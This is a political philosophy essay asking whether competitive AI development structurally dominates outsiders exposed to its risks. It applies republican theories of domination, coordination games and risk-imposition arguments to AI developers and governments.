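# Structural domination without a single dominator in competitive AI development

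## The race to build advanced AI and the people outside it

In political philosophy, a person is dominated when they are subject to power they cannot check. The usual examples involve two parties, such as a master and a slave or a tyrant and a subject. Some philosophers think that norms, institutions and practices can also dominate people, even when nobody in particular controls them, and call this structural domination. The competition to build advanced artificial intelligence is a hard test for that idea. Many firms and several states take part, none of them controls the outcome, and people outside the competition bear some of the risk.

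Competitive AI development is a race in the sense that firms and states are trying to build the most capable AI, and each expects to lose ground if it slows down alone. A developer is a firm or state body that builds AI models at or near the most capable level. An outsider is a person exposed to the risks of the race who neither takes part in it nor has a say over those who do.

### Who is racing

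In late 2026, a few American companies lead the field. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the contest at the front as largely among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. China has dozens of model makers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, and by Gul's account they compete as hard with one another as with foreign rivals. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and Meituan, a food delivery company, entered in June 2026 with a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Because developers can emerge from unrelated businesses, any list of them goes out of date quickly. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral, in Paris, but the European Union matters to the race more as a regulator than as a competitor.

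The United States has a short lead over China in AI. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and let anyone download its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Chris McGuire, interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, put China about six to eight months behind. A developer with that lead could reasonably expect a rival to catch up if it paused for half a year.

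AI development may not be a single race. Gul thinks that American companies aim at artificial general intelligence while China cares more about practical uses and spreading the technology through its economy. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing along other axes, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's policy. Even so, a firm can fear losing ground to rivals that have a different goal, and that fear is what matters for outsiders.

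### Governments, and two kinds of rivalry

Governments both promote and restrict AI developers. The US government's website, under the heading *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". In November 2026 it changed its export rules to hold China back. Chinese companies had been legally getting as much as a quarter of their computing power from Nvidia chips in other countries, mostly Malaysia, and the change ended that access, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026). The US government also placed export controls on the Mythos and Fable models of Anthropic, a US company, and lifted them once the company had added safeguards, as the Washington Examiner reported alongside Zimmermann's *New Chinese AI chatbot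 Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (2026).

Firms compete for customers, investors and staff, but a government could in principle bind every firm on its territory with a single rule, so none would lose ground to domestic rivals by complying. States compete for security and standing, and no authority above them can bind them all in this way.

In practice, commercial and strategic motives mix. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that in November 2026 two senior House Republicans urged President Trump to back low-cost American models, arguing that China's growing dominance threatened US economic security. They treated a worry about market share as a national concern. Conversely, the new export rule is a strategic measure that may benefit American companies commercially, since they could end up using the chips in Malaysia themselves.

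### How experts rate the danger

The most detailed recent attempt to quantify the danger is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after each round, when they read one another's ratings and reasons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports three rounds held between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. One of the 24 risks they rated was "competitive dynamics", defined as AI developers or "state-like actors" racing to develop, deploy and apply AI for strategic or economic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. This definition covers rivalry between developers and between state-like actors. Under it, the danger comes from the systems they release, and rivalry contributes by making them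 careless.

Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 68 of the 272 declared expertise in competitive dynamics. Each divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6) if companies and governments carry on as they are. Mean severity was 3.49 out of 5, tied for highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell to about 7% for a scenario in which companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

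These figures are less certain than they look. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with good track records do. An expensive failure that killed nobody would also count as a catastrophe under the money threshold, so 16.6% is not the probability of mass death. The researchers deliberately left the "pragmatic" efforts vague, so the experts probably had different policies in mind when they gave the estimates behind the 7% figure. The last round closed a year ago, before Kimi K3 and many other developments. The ranking is also uncertain, because the top five risks are within 0.05 points of one another.

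The experts' written reasons are more useful here than their numerical estimates. One compared AI to the car and chemical industries and expected firms to release models even when they privately thought serious harm was likely. Another attributed severe scenarios to cutting corners on safety and pressure to deploy. A third thought industry could make the race less intense quite easily with a little coordination, but was less sure about states. In these accounts, nobody wants the catastrophe, but each firm accepts somewhat more risk than it would without rivals, and people elsewhere bear part of that risk.

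### Two outsiders

Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts who was most vulnerable to each risk and who was most responsible for dealing with it. For nearly all 24 risks, the experts judged AI users and "affected stakeholders" (those AI affects indirectly) to be highly or extremely vulnerable. They gave most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. One expert wrote that affected stakeholders "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

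Two imaginary people illustrate this position. The first is a nurse in Zambia, a country with no advanced AI developer. Her parliament cannot license the leading models or delay their release, and her courts have little power over the companies that make them. If a hastily tested system helps someone spread a pathogen or bring down a payment network, she may be harmed even if she has never used a chatbot. Africa is also barely represented in the expert estimates, since 167 members of the Delphi panel gave North America or Europe as their region and two gave Africa.

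The second is an electrician in Ohio. He can vote for representatives who can change the laws that several of the leading developers operate under, so he is an outsider only if his vote gives him no effective check. There are some grounds for thinking it doesn't. His national government treats winning the race as a goal, and in December 2025 it issued an executive order against state laws that, in its view, obstruct national AI policy, which weakens his state legislature.

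He also cannot see much of what companies are doing. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies and found that almost none acknowledged competitive dynamics as a risk. Several leading developers were missing from the sample because they were not listed on a stock exchange, and a company may manage a risk that it never mentions. His vote has no influence over Moonshot or the government in Beijing, so he is in the same position as the nurse in relation to them.

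His case is still the weaker one, because someone could reasonably argue that a vote in a working democracy is a check, though a slow one that he shares with many people who may disagree with him.

### The kind master

Both of them face a risk that other people create. Whether that amounts to domination depends on an idea from the republican tradition, a line of thought about freedom that dates back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* opens its discussion of freedom with the standard illustration, a well-meaning slave owner. The law allows him to treat his slaves more or less as he pleases, even to whip them on a whim, but he happens to leave them alone.

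Republicans reject the view that freedom is simply the absence of interference, where interfering with someone means worsening their choices by blocking, penalising, threatening or deceiving them. On that view, these slaves would be largely free, and a slave who learned to read his master's moods, and so stayed on his good side, would become freer. Republicans find this absurd, because the slave can do as he likes only while his master is content to let him, and he has no means of holding his master to it. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, makes the same point with a doorkeeper. Every door in front of you is open, but the doorkeeper can shut any of them at his own discretion, so whichever one you walk through, you depend on him to leave it open.

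Domination is therefore different from harm. The kind master's slaves are better off than a brutal master's, but he is still their master. Domination also differs from interference, and either can occur without the other. In another of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses her that evening, he interferes with her choice, but he does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions and has to answer to her for it.

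Bad luck, such as a drought or a disease, can ruin a person's life, but it dominates them only metaphorically, because a complaint of domination is a complaint against other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) makes this distinction and notes that vulnerability to weather and illness is part of being an animal, although societies often make it much worse.

The nurse's situation is closer to a variant of the kind master case, in which an imperial power rules a colony whose people have no political rights but, for its own reasons, mostly neglects them. Joseph Priestley thought in 1769 that Britain's American colonies were in servitude even though they were lightly governed, since a power that could compel them to pay one penny could compel them to pay their last. Like the colonists, the nurse may be affected by decisions made in places where she has no standing.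 An important difference is that the colonists could name the power that ruled them, whereas she would have to name many firms and governments, none of which claims to rule Zambia.

### A race has no will

The master in the example has a will, and his slaves live with the possibility that his mood will change, however gently he behaves today. Pettit's doorkeeper has a will too, as does an imperial government in its way, but the race does not. No one chose its overall pace or settled how much risk the nurse should bear, so there is no one whose favor she could try to keep. If Anthropic stopped work tomorrow, she would still face OpenAI, Google and Moonshot, and each of those could say something similar about the rest. Whether they could all stop together is a separate question.

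Unlike a drought, the race to build advanced AI is the product of people's choices. Companies pick their release dates and governments write the export rules, and they could have done otherwise. Philosophers disagree about whether this is enough for the race to count as dominating the people outside it. For Pettit, someone is dominated only if some agent, an individual or an organised body, has control over their choices. Others hold that a system of norms and practices can dominate people without such an agent. It is also possible that the race wrongs or endangers outsiders in some way that "domination" does not describe.

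Are the nurse and the electrician dominated? And who, if anyone, must answer to them for the risk they bear?

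## Why agent-centred republicans say domination needs an agent

Philip Pettit and Frank Lovett, two leading defenders of the agent-centred view, think that only an individual or a suitably organised group can dominate someone. They would therefore not call the nurse in Zambia dominated without knowing who dominates her, even though she bears the same risk whether or not anyone can identify its source. They argue that if the mere possibility of other people ganging up on you were enough for domination, practically everyone would dominate everyone else, and a word used to condemn slavery would apply equally to ordinary relations, such as those between customers in a café.

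### What the definitions require

Most of the recent debate starts from a three-part definition in Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism*, which his critic Dorothea Gädeke quotes in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2019). One party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in some of the choices the other person faces. Because the definition requires only a capacity, a kind master who never uses his power still dominates. Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that he uses "arbitrary" descriptively, for power that nobody checks, and not as a moral judgement. Because the definition refers to particular choices, a person can be dominated in some choices and not in others. In one of Pettit's examples, an employer has the power to fire an employee for speaking out for or against the government. He dominates her in that choice even if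 he always lets her say what she likes at election time, though he may have no power over where she lives.

In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) say that A is free in a choice to the extent that no B has an uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily in it, where A and B are individuals or suitably organised groups. B must therefore be able to act voluntarily, which rules out a hurricane, a market price or a race.

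B's ability to interfere is uncontrolled if A is safe only while B stays well disposed. Republicans disagree about who must control it. Some think it must be A, directly or indirectly, while others would accept a constitution or third parties who take A's side. They agree that the protection must survive a change in what B wants, however unlikely the change. Critics often take this to mean that republicans ignore probability. Lovett and Pettit reply that no protection is perfect, so protecting A always means raising the probability that B won't interfere, whatever B wants. On their view, A isn't protected merely because B is unlikely to want to interfere.

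For Pettit, making an option more likely to bring some disadvantage counts as interference. He also requires that the agent interfere knowingly, which some other philosophers of freedom do not. Similarly, an agent that does not know it has the means to interfere does not yet dominate anyone, because it could not use those means on purpose.

Pettit limits the political complaint about domination to the basic liberties, the choices that matter for a flourishing life in a given society, such as speaking, associating with others, moving home and making contracts. People need enough security in these, equally with everyone else, and he uses what he calls the eyeball test to say how much is enough. A has enough protection if she can look B in the eye without any reason for fear or deference that comes from B's power to interfere. Whether she passes depends on whether she has such a reason, not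 on how timid or brave she is.

### Structures dominate "in a derived sense"

Lovett and Pettit reject the criticism, sometimes made of agent-centred republicans, that they treat domination as a private affair between two people. In the American South before the Civil War, a master's power rested on laws and customs that he had not made. Northerners who enforced the Fugitive Slave Act helped sustain slavery, and nineteenth-century employers who by custom would not hire women made wives more dependent on their husbands. Responsibility for domination can therefore extend well beyond the dominators.

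Lovett and Pettit are willing to say that such structures dominate people, but only "in a derived sense", because they help some agents to dominate others in the basic sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows the philosopher Rafeeq Hasan in calling this the facilitation view. On this view, without slaveholders the laws of slavery would empower nobody, and so would not dominate anyone even in the derived sense.

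The agent-centred and structural views differ when no dominator has arrived yet. The encyclopedia describes a worker who owns no land or tools and has not taken a job, but must take one under some boss or other to earn a living. Some labour republicans, who applied republican ideas to industrial capitalism, thought she was already dominated. An agent-centred republican would say that the structure only makes domination likely for now, and that a boss will dominate her once she is hired.

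Agent-centred republicans say domination needs an agent because slaves and subjects complain of living by someone's permission, and only something with a will can give or withdraw permission. The requirement also gives reformers a definite task, which is to find whoever holds the power and put a check on it. It may seem grudging, since a person's prospects are the same whether or not her situation is called domination. Something may still be badly wrong where nobody holds such power, but the problem is not a missing check on a dominator.

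### Simpson's objection

Groups pose a problem for this view. As Keith Dowding put it in *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem* (2011), there is always some coalition of other people who could dominate any given person, so it seems that nobody can ever have republican freedom. Pettit answered that only actual coalitions dominate, not potential ones.

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argued that Pettit could not consistently give this answer. Republicans rely on the state to protect citizens from one another, but citizens must then be able to resist the state, in the last resort by revolution, or it will dominate them. No citizen can carry out a revolution alone, and citizens are not usually organised for one. If they have the power to resist now, it is only because they could get together. But your neighbours could also get together and attack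 you. So either potential coalitions have real powers, in which case other people always dominate you, or they don't, in which case the state does.

Simpson's main cases involve a slave with three masters. No master is strong enough to interfere with him alone, but any two together are. Suppose that one master is ready to interfere, but the other two are benevolent and refuse to join in. Simpson thinks it obvious that the slave is dominated, because he does as he likes only while both of them keep refusing. Now suppose that all three are benevolent. The only thing that has changed is one master's intentions, and republicans themselves hold that a master's good intentions do not make a slave free. It would also still be wise for the slave to ingratiate himself with all three, and Pettit elsewhere treats having to do so as a mark of unfreedom.

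To show that this is more than a puzzle, Simpson describes a Dalit, a man from a caste once called untouchable, drawing water at a village well that upper castes also use. Within living memory, villagers lynched Dalits for this. Suppose that everyone in the village has since come to reject caste, and that he draws his water without thinking about danger. Only the villagers' own convictions stop them from attacking him, and by republican standards those are no better a safeguard than the kind master's mood.

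Simpson proposes that a group already has the power to interfere if, with everything else unchanged, its members would succeed were each of them to will to interfere by coordinating with the others. The three benevolent masters have this power, as do countless other groups that will never form. Rather than conclude that we are all slaves, he thinks that freedom has to depend partly on other people's virtue, and that republicans should give up the idea that only external checks can secure it.

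### What a group needs before it can act

Lovett and Pettit concede that if every potential team had the powers Simpson gives it, domination would be inescapable and self-restraint would not end it. But they reply that most potential teams don't have these powers, because wanting to do something together is not enough to make people able to do it.

There are several ways in which people can together bring about what none of them could alone. Consumers move prices by shopping, without coordinating or having a joint purpose, so Lovett and Pettit call them a multitude, a term they take from Hobbes. A company is a group agent. It has procedures for reaching common judgements, keeping to common purposes and getting its staff to act on them, which give it an enduring will that can deal with unforeseen situations. People who boycott a shop fall between a multitude and a group agent. They coordinate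 on purpose, but only for one limited aim they happen to share, and Lovett and Pettit follow Simpson in calling them a team.

Companies and boycotters can dominate, because they can decide to interfere. The hard case is people who could form a team but have not. Lovett and Pettit imagine a woman who runs the same route through a city park every evening. Any two of the people who live nearby could attack her successfully, though none could do it alone. Suppose two of these neighbours, picked at random, each want to attack her and would gladly do it with the other. Do they dominate her?

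Lovett and Pettit say no, because the neighbours must also be aware of their shared wish, be aware that they are both aware of it, and both see some way of acting on it, such as a time and a place to meet along her route. Ordinary neighbours don't meet these conditions. They can't easily find out about each other, since anyone who asks around for help mugging a runner risks disgrace or worse. If two of them did find each other and make a plan, they would be an actual team, in effect a gang, and the runner would need the law to protect her from them.

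Lovett and Pettit accept that a group somewhere between strangers and a gang can dominate. Its members have no shared wish to interfere, but if they had one, they would know of it and know how to act on it. Lovett and Pettit call such a group a capable team. Their example is a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, which has no formal colour bar but where all the customers are white. A Black man comes in for coffee. Every customer knows that if one of them tells him to get out, the others won't object and will help to force him out if he refuses. The customers dominate him even if nobody says anything and he drinks his coffee in peace.

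Lovett and Pettit use the same idea to answer Simpson's point about revolution. In a healthy democracy, people expect others to back them if they protest against an unconstitutional government, and civic groups are ready to organise the protest. This makes the people a capable team against the government, but not against a random citizen, because someone who tried to rouse the public against her would mostly be condemned. Lovett and Pettit admit that where people are too frightened or too indifferent to support a protester, they may lose the ability to check the state. The electrician in Ohio controls very little with his single vote, and what protection he has from his own government depends on whether other Americans would act with him.

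The case of the three masters is harder for this view. Lovett and Pettit point out that Simpson never says whether the masters could learn each other's wishes and agree on a plan. If they could do so at once, they are a capable team and dominate the slave, however kind they are; otherwise they don't. But three masters might very easily become such a team, and any defiance by the slave might prompt them to. Lovett and Pettit grant that he could then have good reason to fear and defer to them although they do not yet dominate him. They explain that the eyeball test only assesses whether someone has enough protection against a power that already exists, whereas his fear comes from the probability that the masters will acquire one.

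This is the weakest part of the reply. A slave who has to be careful around three men who could easily agree to act together lives much like a slave with one kind master, and the kind master was objectionable because the slave had to be careful around him. Drawing the line at the moment when the masters' awareness becomes mutual may be consistent, but it is hard to see why that moment should matter so much. The distinction is more convincing where the obstacles to acting together are large and lasting, as they are for the neighbours by the park. Simpson answered Lovett and Pettit in *Freedom and Trust* (2019), and the argument has continued since.

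### A game in which wanting is not enough

In *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, Ingham and Lovett (2019) use a small game to make the reply more precise. Two strangers could stop a traveller from passing through town, but only if both help. Suppose each stranger loses 3 by helping and gains 5 if the traveller stays away, and both know these numbers.

The two strangers choose at the same time whether to help, and then the traveller decides whether to go. She would rather travel, but if both strangers have helped, the journey has become bad enough that she stays at home. If only one or neither has helped, she sets out. Each stranger's payoff depends on the other's choice as follows.

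| | The other helps | The other doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps** | 5 − 3 = 2 | −3 |
| **Doesn't help** | 0 | 0 |

If each stranger expects the other to help, helping brings 2 and holding back brings 0, so both help and the traveller stays at home. This outcome is an equilibrium because neither would gain by changing course alone. If each expects the other not to help, helping would bring a loss of 3 and achieve nothing, so both hold back and the traveller goes on her way. This is also an equilibrium, even though both strangers would prefer to stop her and each come out 2 ahead. Only their expectations of each other keep them in this deadlock.

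Ingham and Lovett say that a group has the ability to frustrate someone's choice if two conditions hold. The person would give way if the members acted together, and the members would act together if each of them wanted the result enough. The first condition holds in either equilibrium, because the traveller would give way to the strangers if they acted together. The second holds only when the strangers expect each other's help. If the value of stopping her rises from 5 to 50, the payoff when both help rises to 47 (the top left cell of the table), but a stranger who helps alone still loses 3. So if each is sure that the other will do nothing, both still do nothing. Ingham and Lovett conclude that the deadlocked strangers lack the ability to stop her and so do not dominate her.

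This answers the charge that republicans treat groups more leniently than they treat the kind master. The master leaves his slave alone because he wants to, and he would act differently if he wanted to. If the deadlocked strangers' wants changed, the traveller would still get through. Her safety does not depend on their goodwill, and republicans have always demanded this independence of a safeguard. Simpson's test misses this because it assumes that everyone wills to interfere by coordinating, when the point at issue is whether they would manage to coordinate.

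However, the deadlock depends on each stranger being sure that the other won't help. A stranger who values the result at 5 gains on average by helping if the chance that the other will help is above 60%. At a value of 50, the chance only has to be above 6%, and at 500, little more than half a percent is enough. People who care enormously about the result may therefore help even when they think others are very unlikely to, and their example may encourage more people to help. Ingham and Lovett agree that if such a chain reaction would happen, the group has the ability after all, but they think that in many cases we can ignore the sort of person who would start it.

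Agent-centred republicans define when we may ignore the possibility that someone is a certain kind of person. We may ignore it when nobody would behave differently if it became common knowledge that he isn't, meaning that everyone knew it, everyone knew that everyone knew it, and so on. Your housemate could in principle be deranged enough to go to prison for the sake of locking you in, but people already live as though he isn't, so we may ignore that possibility.

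By contrast, a husband under traditional family law could forbid his wife to take a job. She may be certain that he never would, but employers who aren't certain have less reason to recruit her, so she has less reason to train. If it became common knowledge that he would never object, she and the employers would act differently. His possible objection therefore counts, and he dominates her, even if she is sure it will never come.

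In practice, strangers face worse obstacles than those in the game. They usually don't know what the others want, and when a job doesn't need everyone, each can hope that the rest will do it. Ingham and Lovett note that the players could be companies instead of people, and apply the same reasoning to companies in a competitive market.

### Where Pettit stands now

Pettit returned to these questions in 2026 because Niko Kolodny, another political philosopher, had renewed the attack. Kolodny asks whether you would suffer if every other will in the world turned against you. It seems that you would, so on the republican view everybody is dominated. Pettit replies that Kolodny confuses two kinds of possibility. One is that an agent could interfere with you, using a power it has today. The other is that such an agent may come into being. An agent dominates you only if it already has the power.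 The chance that one will appear should worry you no more than its likelihood warrants.

Kolodny also objected to the awareness condition. He argued that if people have the means to harm you but haven't noticed, their ignorance is hardly an external check, and they will probably find out. Pettit accepts that they probably will, but he thinks this shows that domination is likely to arise, not that it already exists.

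In 2019 he and Lovett gave teams only an "episodic will", one that covers a few situations. He now says that he had restricted the idea of a will to group agents with a more open range of action, and he has dropped that restriction. He distinguishes collectives by how they get their plans. A local council responsible for public safety makes new plans as problems come up. The lifesavers it hires for the beach have a plan for each of a few emergencies, such as a swimmer caught in a current, and follow whichever one fits. Both kinds of collective can dominate; the lifesavers would dominate the swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

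This makes it somewhat easier for a loose group to count as a dominator, since it no longer needs anything like a company's organisation. Its members must still share a plan, and each must expect the others to play their part. Pettit gives the example of drivers, who together avoid collisions by following the rules of the road. It does not follow that they could together attack cyclists, because they share no plan for doing so.

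### Applying this to the race

Companies and governments are group agents by any of these standards, so the race includes many agents that could in principle dominate someone. It is harder to say whether the developers also dominate outsiders together, as the customers in the segregated café dominated the man who came in for coffee.

Ingham and Lovett's game is about people who want something from their victim. The two strangers want the traveller to stay at home, and they have the ability to dominate her if they could deliberately make that happen. Nobody in the AI race wants anything in particular from the nurse in Zambia. We could ask whether the leading developers could stop her from collecting her salary if they all wanted to, but the danger she faces is that one of them may rush out a system, with the others close behind, and bring down a payment network without considering people like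 her.

The numbers in the table fit the nurse's situation if "helping" means delaying a release for more safety tests. Suppose a developer who delays loses ground worth 3, and the added safety is worth 5 to each of two developers but comes about only if both delay. If each expects the other to release without delay, both will. The strangers fail to coordinate in the same way, but their failure leaves the traveller free to go where she likes, while the developers' failure leaves the nurse exposed.

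Even so, Lovett and Pettit's reasoning implies that the deadlocked pair does not dominate her. A person can live by someone's permission only if that someone is able to give it, and two developers who cannot arrange a joint delay cannot spare her this risk. Either developer may still have enough power to harm her by itself, but that would be a reason to call that developer, rather than the pair, a dominator.

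Kindness may also protect the nurse less than it protects the slave. If all three masters are kind, the slave is safe for now, though republicans object that kindness is a poor guarantee. The nurse may lack even that temporary safety if all the developers are kind, because each of them would still lose ground by delaying alone. One could reasonably think this is worse than having a kind master. An agent-centred republican can agree, and add that a predicament can be worse than domination without being domination. But if we expect "domination" to cover every way in which other people's choices can put someone at their mercy, the nurse's case shows how much the agent-centred view leaves out.

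Lovett and Pettit's own account of democracy suggests a way to resist this conclusion. They say that the citizens of a democracy are more than a multitude, despite their quarrels, because they all go along with the aim of playing by democratic rules. They compare these citizens to opponents at tennis or chess, who each want to win but share the aim of having a game. Rival developers also compete under common rules, including the law of contract and property, and want to beat each other at roughly the same thing, so perhaps they are a team too.

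The comparison between developers and tennis players doesn't hold up well. A tennis player needs an opponent to get what she came for, but a developer's rivals are in its way, and if they all dropped out it would get what it wanted more cheaply. Following the rules of a market is also evidently not enough to make a team of people who have no further purpose in common, since shoppers obey the law of contract and Lovett and Pettit still class them as a multitude.

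Even if the developers were a team, they would be a team for competing under certain rules, and a team can do on purpose only what its shared plans cover. Two tennis players can give the crowd a match, but this gives them no power over the people in the stands. Similarly, the developers' shared plan for competing would not be a shared plan for deciding how much risk the nurse should bear.

In the sixteenth century, Étienne de La Boétie argued that people who keep a despot in power by paying his taxes and obeying his laws could bring him down by ceasing to do so. Pettit thinks this is a fallacy, because each subject may expect the others to go on paying and have no idea who would stop if he did. Developers who together keep the AI race going may likewise be unable to end it, since keeping it going would not give them a plan for stopping.

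The answer then depends on whether the developers are as badly placed to coordinate as La Boétie's subjects. Only a few developers are at the front, and they know a great deal about each other, so they look more like the three masters than like strangers who live near a park. If they could readily agree to slow down whenever they all wished to, the nurse's exposure would depend on a decision they could make together, and she would have a much stronger claim to be dominated on the agent-centred view. It would then matter less that none of them means her any harm, since the kind master also dominates without meaning harm.

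If they can't, she may still have a complaint. The Delphi panel's estimates of catastrophe from competitive dynamics would give her what Pettit calls a probability-based cause for concern, rather than one based on someone's power over her. He also accepts that people can suffer an injustice that no offender has committed, such as workers whose skills lose their value because of a new technology. They can complain to the state, even if it was only a bystander, because it can put things right. This helps the electrician more than the nurse, because his government can make rules for several of the leading developers and hers cannot, and Pettit is writing about what a state owes its own citizens.

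The race could dominate either of them only in the derived sense, by helping some agent to get or keep an uncontrolled power over their choices. The obvious candidates are individual developers. Each decides for itself when to release a model, so it does not face the coordination problem that deadlocks a group. On Pettit's account, knowingly making a person's options worse counts as interference even without malice, and making a bad outcome more likely is one way to do so. A developer that releases a model knowing that it adds to the danger for people in Zambia may already be interfering with them in this sense.

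## Whether each developer dominates outsiders through the risk it imposes

If a developer can dominate the nurse in Zambia just by exposing her to danger, the puzzle has a simple answer, which is that OpenAI, Google and Moonshot each dominate her separately, and there is no need to find a single dominator behind the race. Opponents of domination at work usually give the same kind of answer. *Up Close and Personal*, a paper on that subject, calls it the personal domination account, on which the boss dominates the workers because the boss decides how to treat them and they don't control the decision. Unlike a boss, though, a developer gives the nurse no orders and only puts her at risk, so the simple answer depends on whether imposing a risk on someone can be a way of dominating them.

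### The self-driving car and the infected office

Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, argue that one party can dominate others by imposing a risk on them, and they begin with two newspaper stories. In 2018 Google was testing self-driving cars in Chandler, Arizona, and some residents slashed the cars' tyres, threw rocks at them and waved guns. One car had nearly hit the ten-year-old son of a couple named O'Polka. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," his mother said. In the second story, from March 2020, cleaners in San Francisco complained that contractors had sent them, without warning, into Amazon offices that people infected with the coronavirus had used. The company had taken care to inform and protect its technical and financial staff. A cleaner named Carrion, who had a similar experience at Citigroup, said she would not have gone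 to work had she known.

Neither the O'Polkas nor Carrion was harmed, but Maheshwari and Nyholm think they still had a serious complaint because the companies could impose the danger at will and with impunity, that is, without significant consequences for themselves. Car companies had moved their tests from states such as California to Arizona because Arizona's rules were lax, and no law required anyone to consult residents. Carrion's employers alone decided whether to warn her, and she could have lost her job for refusing to work. In both stories, the people at risk had much less power than those who exposed them, could not easily get away, and had no control over the decision.

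Maheshwari and Nyholm also allow that someone can dominate through negligence. They say that Google's car business failed in its duty of care and so replaced the O'Polkas' option of walking safely around their neighbourhood with a riskier one. It could do this without wanting them to be afraid. This makes the account promising for the AI race, in which nobody means the nurse any harm.

### What other explanations leave out

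Philosophers had already offered several explanations of what is wrong with imposing a risk that never turns into harm. They mostly discuss two examples, a friend who plays Russian roulette on you while you sleep and a drunk driver who speeds past you. Aaron James thinks you have an interest in avoiding dangers you don't control. Maheshwari and Nyholm agree, but point out that this leaves out the fact that your friend does control the danger. Rahul Kumar, who explains wrongs by appeal to principles people could reasonably agree to, thinks the driver violates your legitimate expectation that others will keep risks within acceptable limits. Those limits are fairly well settled for roads but not for AI releases, so an outsider who used Kumar's explanation would first have to establish what the limit is.

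John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying traps in someone's path, which leaves them fewer safe ways to go. He thinks that whoever does this wrongly presumes authority over the other person's life. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that Carrion's employers really had that power over her, rather than merely presuming it, and that this was what was wrong. Maria Paola Ferretti drops the idea of authority and looks at how many options the risk actually takes away.

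The difference from Ferretti's view is clearest before a release. Suppose a developer has trained a model that could help someone make a pathogen, and keeps it secure in-house while deciding what to do. If only actual losses count, the nurse has no complaint yet, because she has lost nothing. On the domination account, she already depends on what the developer decides, as the slave depends on the kind master. The developer gained this power by training the model, and releasing it would be one way of using that power. An outsider's complaint could therefore begin when training ends, months before there is any product. Whether it could begin even earlier, when a company has the chips and staff but has not started training, is less clear. A company that could start tomorrow is close to Pettit's line between having a power and being likely to acquire one.

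### One developer and one nurse

One objection to the account is that the risk may contribute nothing to the domination. Employers often dominate their staff already, so Carrion's exposure to the virus could be just another effect of that domination. Maheshwari and Nyholm answer that a new risk can deepen existing domination or extend it to another part of someone's life, such as their health. The nurse's case is a clearer test than Carrion's because she has no contract with any developer and may never use its products, so if a developer dominates her, it must do so through the risk.

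She also has less chance of escape. Carrion could leave her job at a heavy cost, but the nurse has nothing comparable to leave.

It is harder to show that a developer acts at will and with impunity. The US government's temporary export controls on two of Anthropic's models suggest that a leading American company cannot always do as it pleases. But the nurse does not control that government, and it has no obligation to take her side. The electrician in Ohio can at least vote in its elections. Maheshwari and Nyholm treat domination as a matter of degree, so they could say that an American developer dominates him less than it dominates her.

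### Foreseen but not intended

A developer that releases a model wants customers, and any added danger is a side effect. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes an early formulation by Pettit in which unjust interference involves "a more or less intentional attempt to worsen an agent's situation of choice". In Hamilton's example, a Metro passenger takes a seat without knowing that it is the favourite of a woman who gets on several stops later, which spoils her plan but does her no injustice.

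Now suppose he knows she always sits there, but takes the seat because it is near the door. He foresees her disappointment without aiming at it. If interference must be an attempt to worsen her choice, he still has not interfered, but he has by Pettit's more recent standard, which requires only that the agent act knowingly. Bryan (2021), in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, interprets the requirement more loosely still, as concerning where the constraint comes from rather than the agent's attitude. This excludes earthquakes and our inability to jump ten feet in the air, but includes any constraint that results from intentional action.

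The narrow reading is hard to defend. It implies that a factory owner who poisons a river out of spite interferes with the people downstream, but one who does it to save money does not, even though those people are equally at the mercy of both. Bryan's reading may go too far the other way, because it would count even Hamilton's innocent passenger as interfering, since he sat down on purpose. It seems reasonable to draw the line at knowledge of the likely harm. A company that released a model it privately thought likely to do serious harm, as one expert on the Delphi panel expected firms to do, would clearly be interfering.

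A developer that sincerely but carelessly believes its model is safe is a harder case. Maheshwari and Nyholm can call it negligent and still say that it dominates. Pettit's condition may imply that it does not, which would have the awkward result that a developer could avoid dominating people by not investigating its models' dangers.

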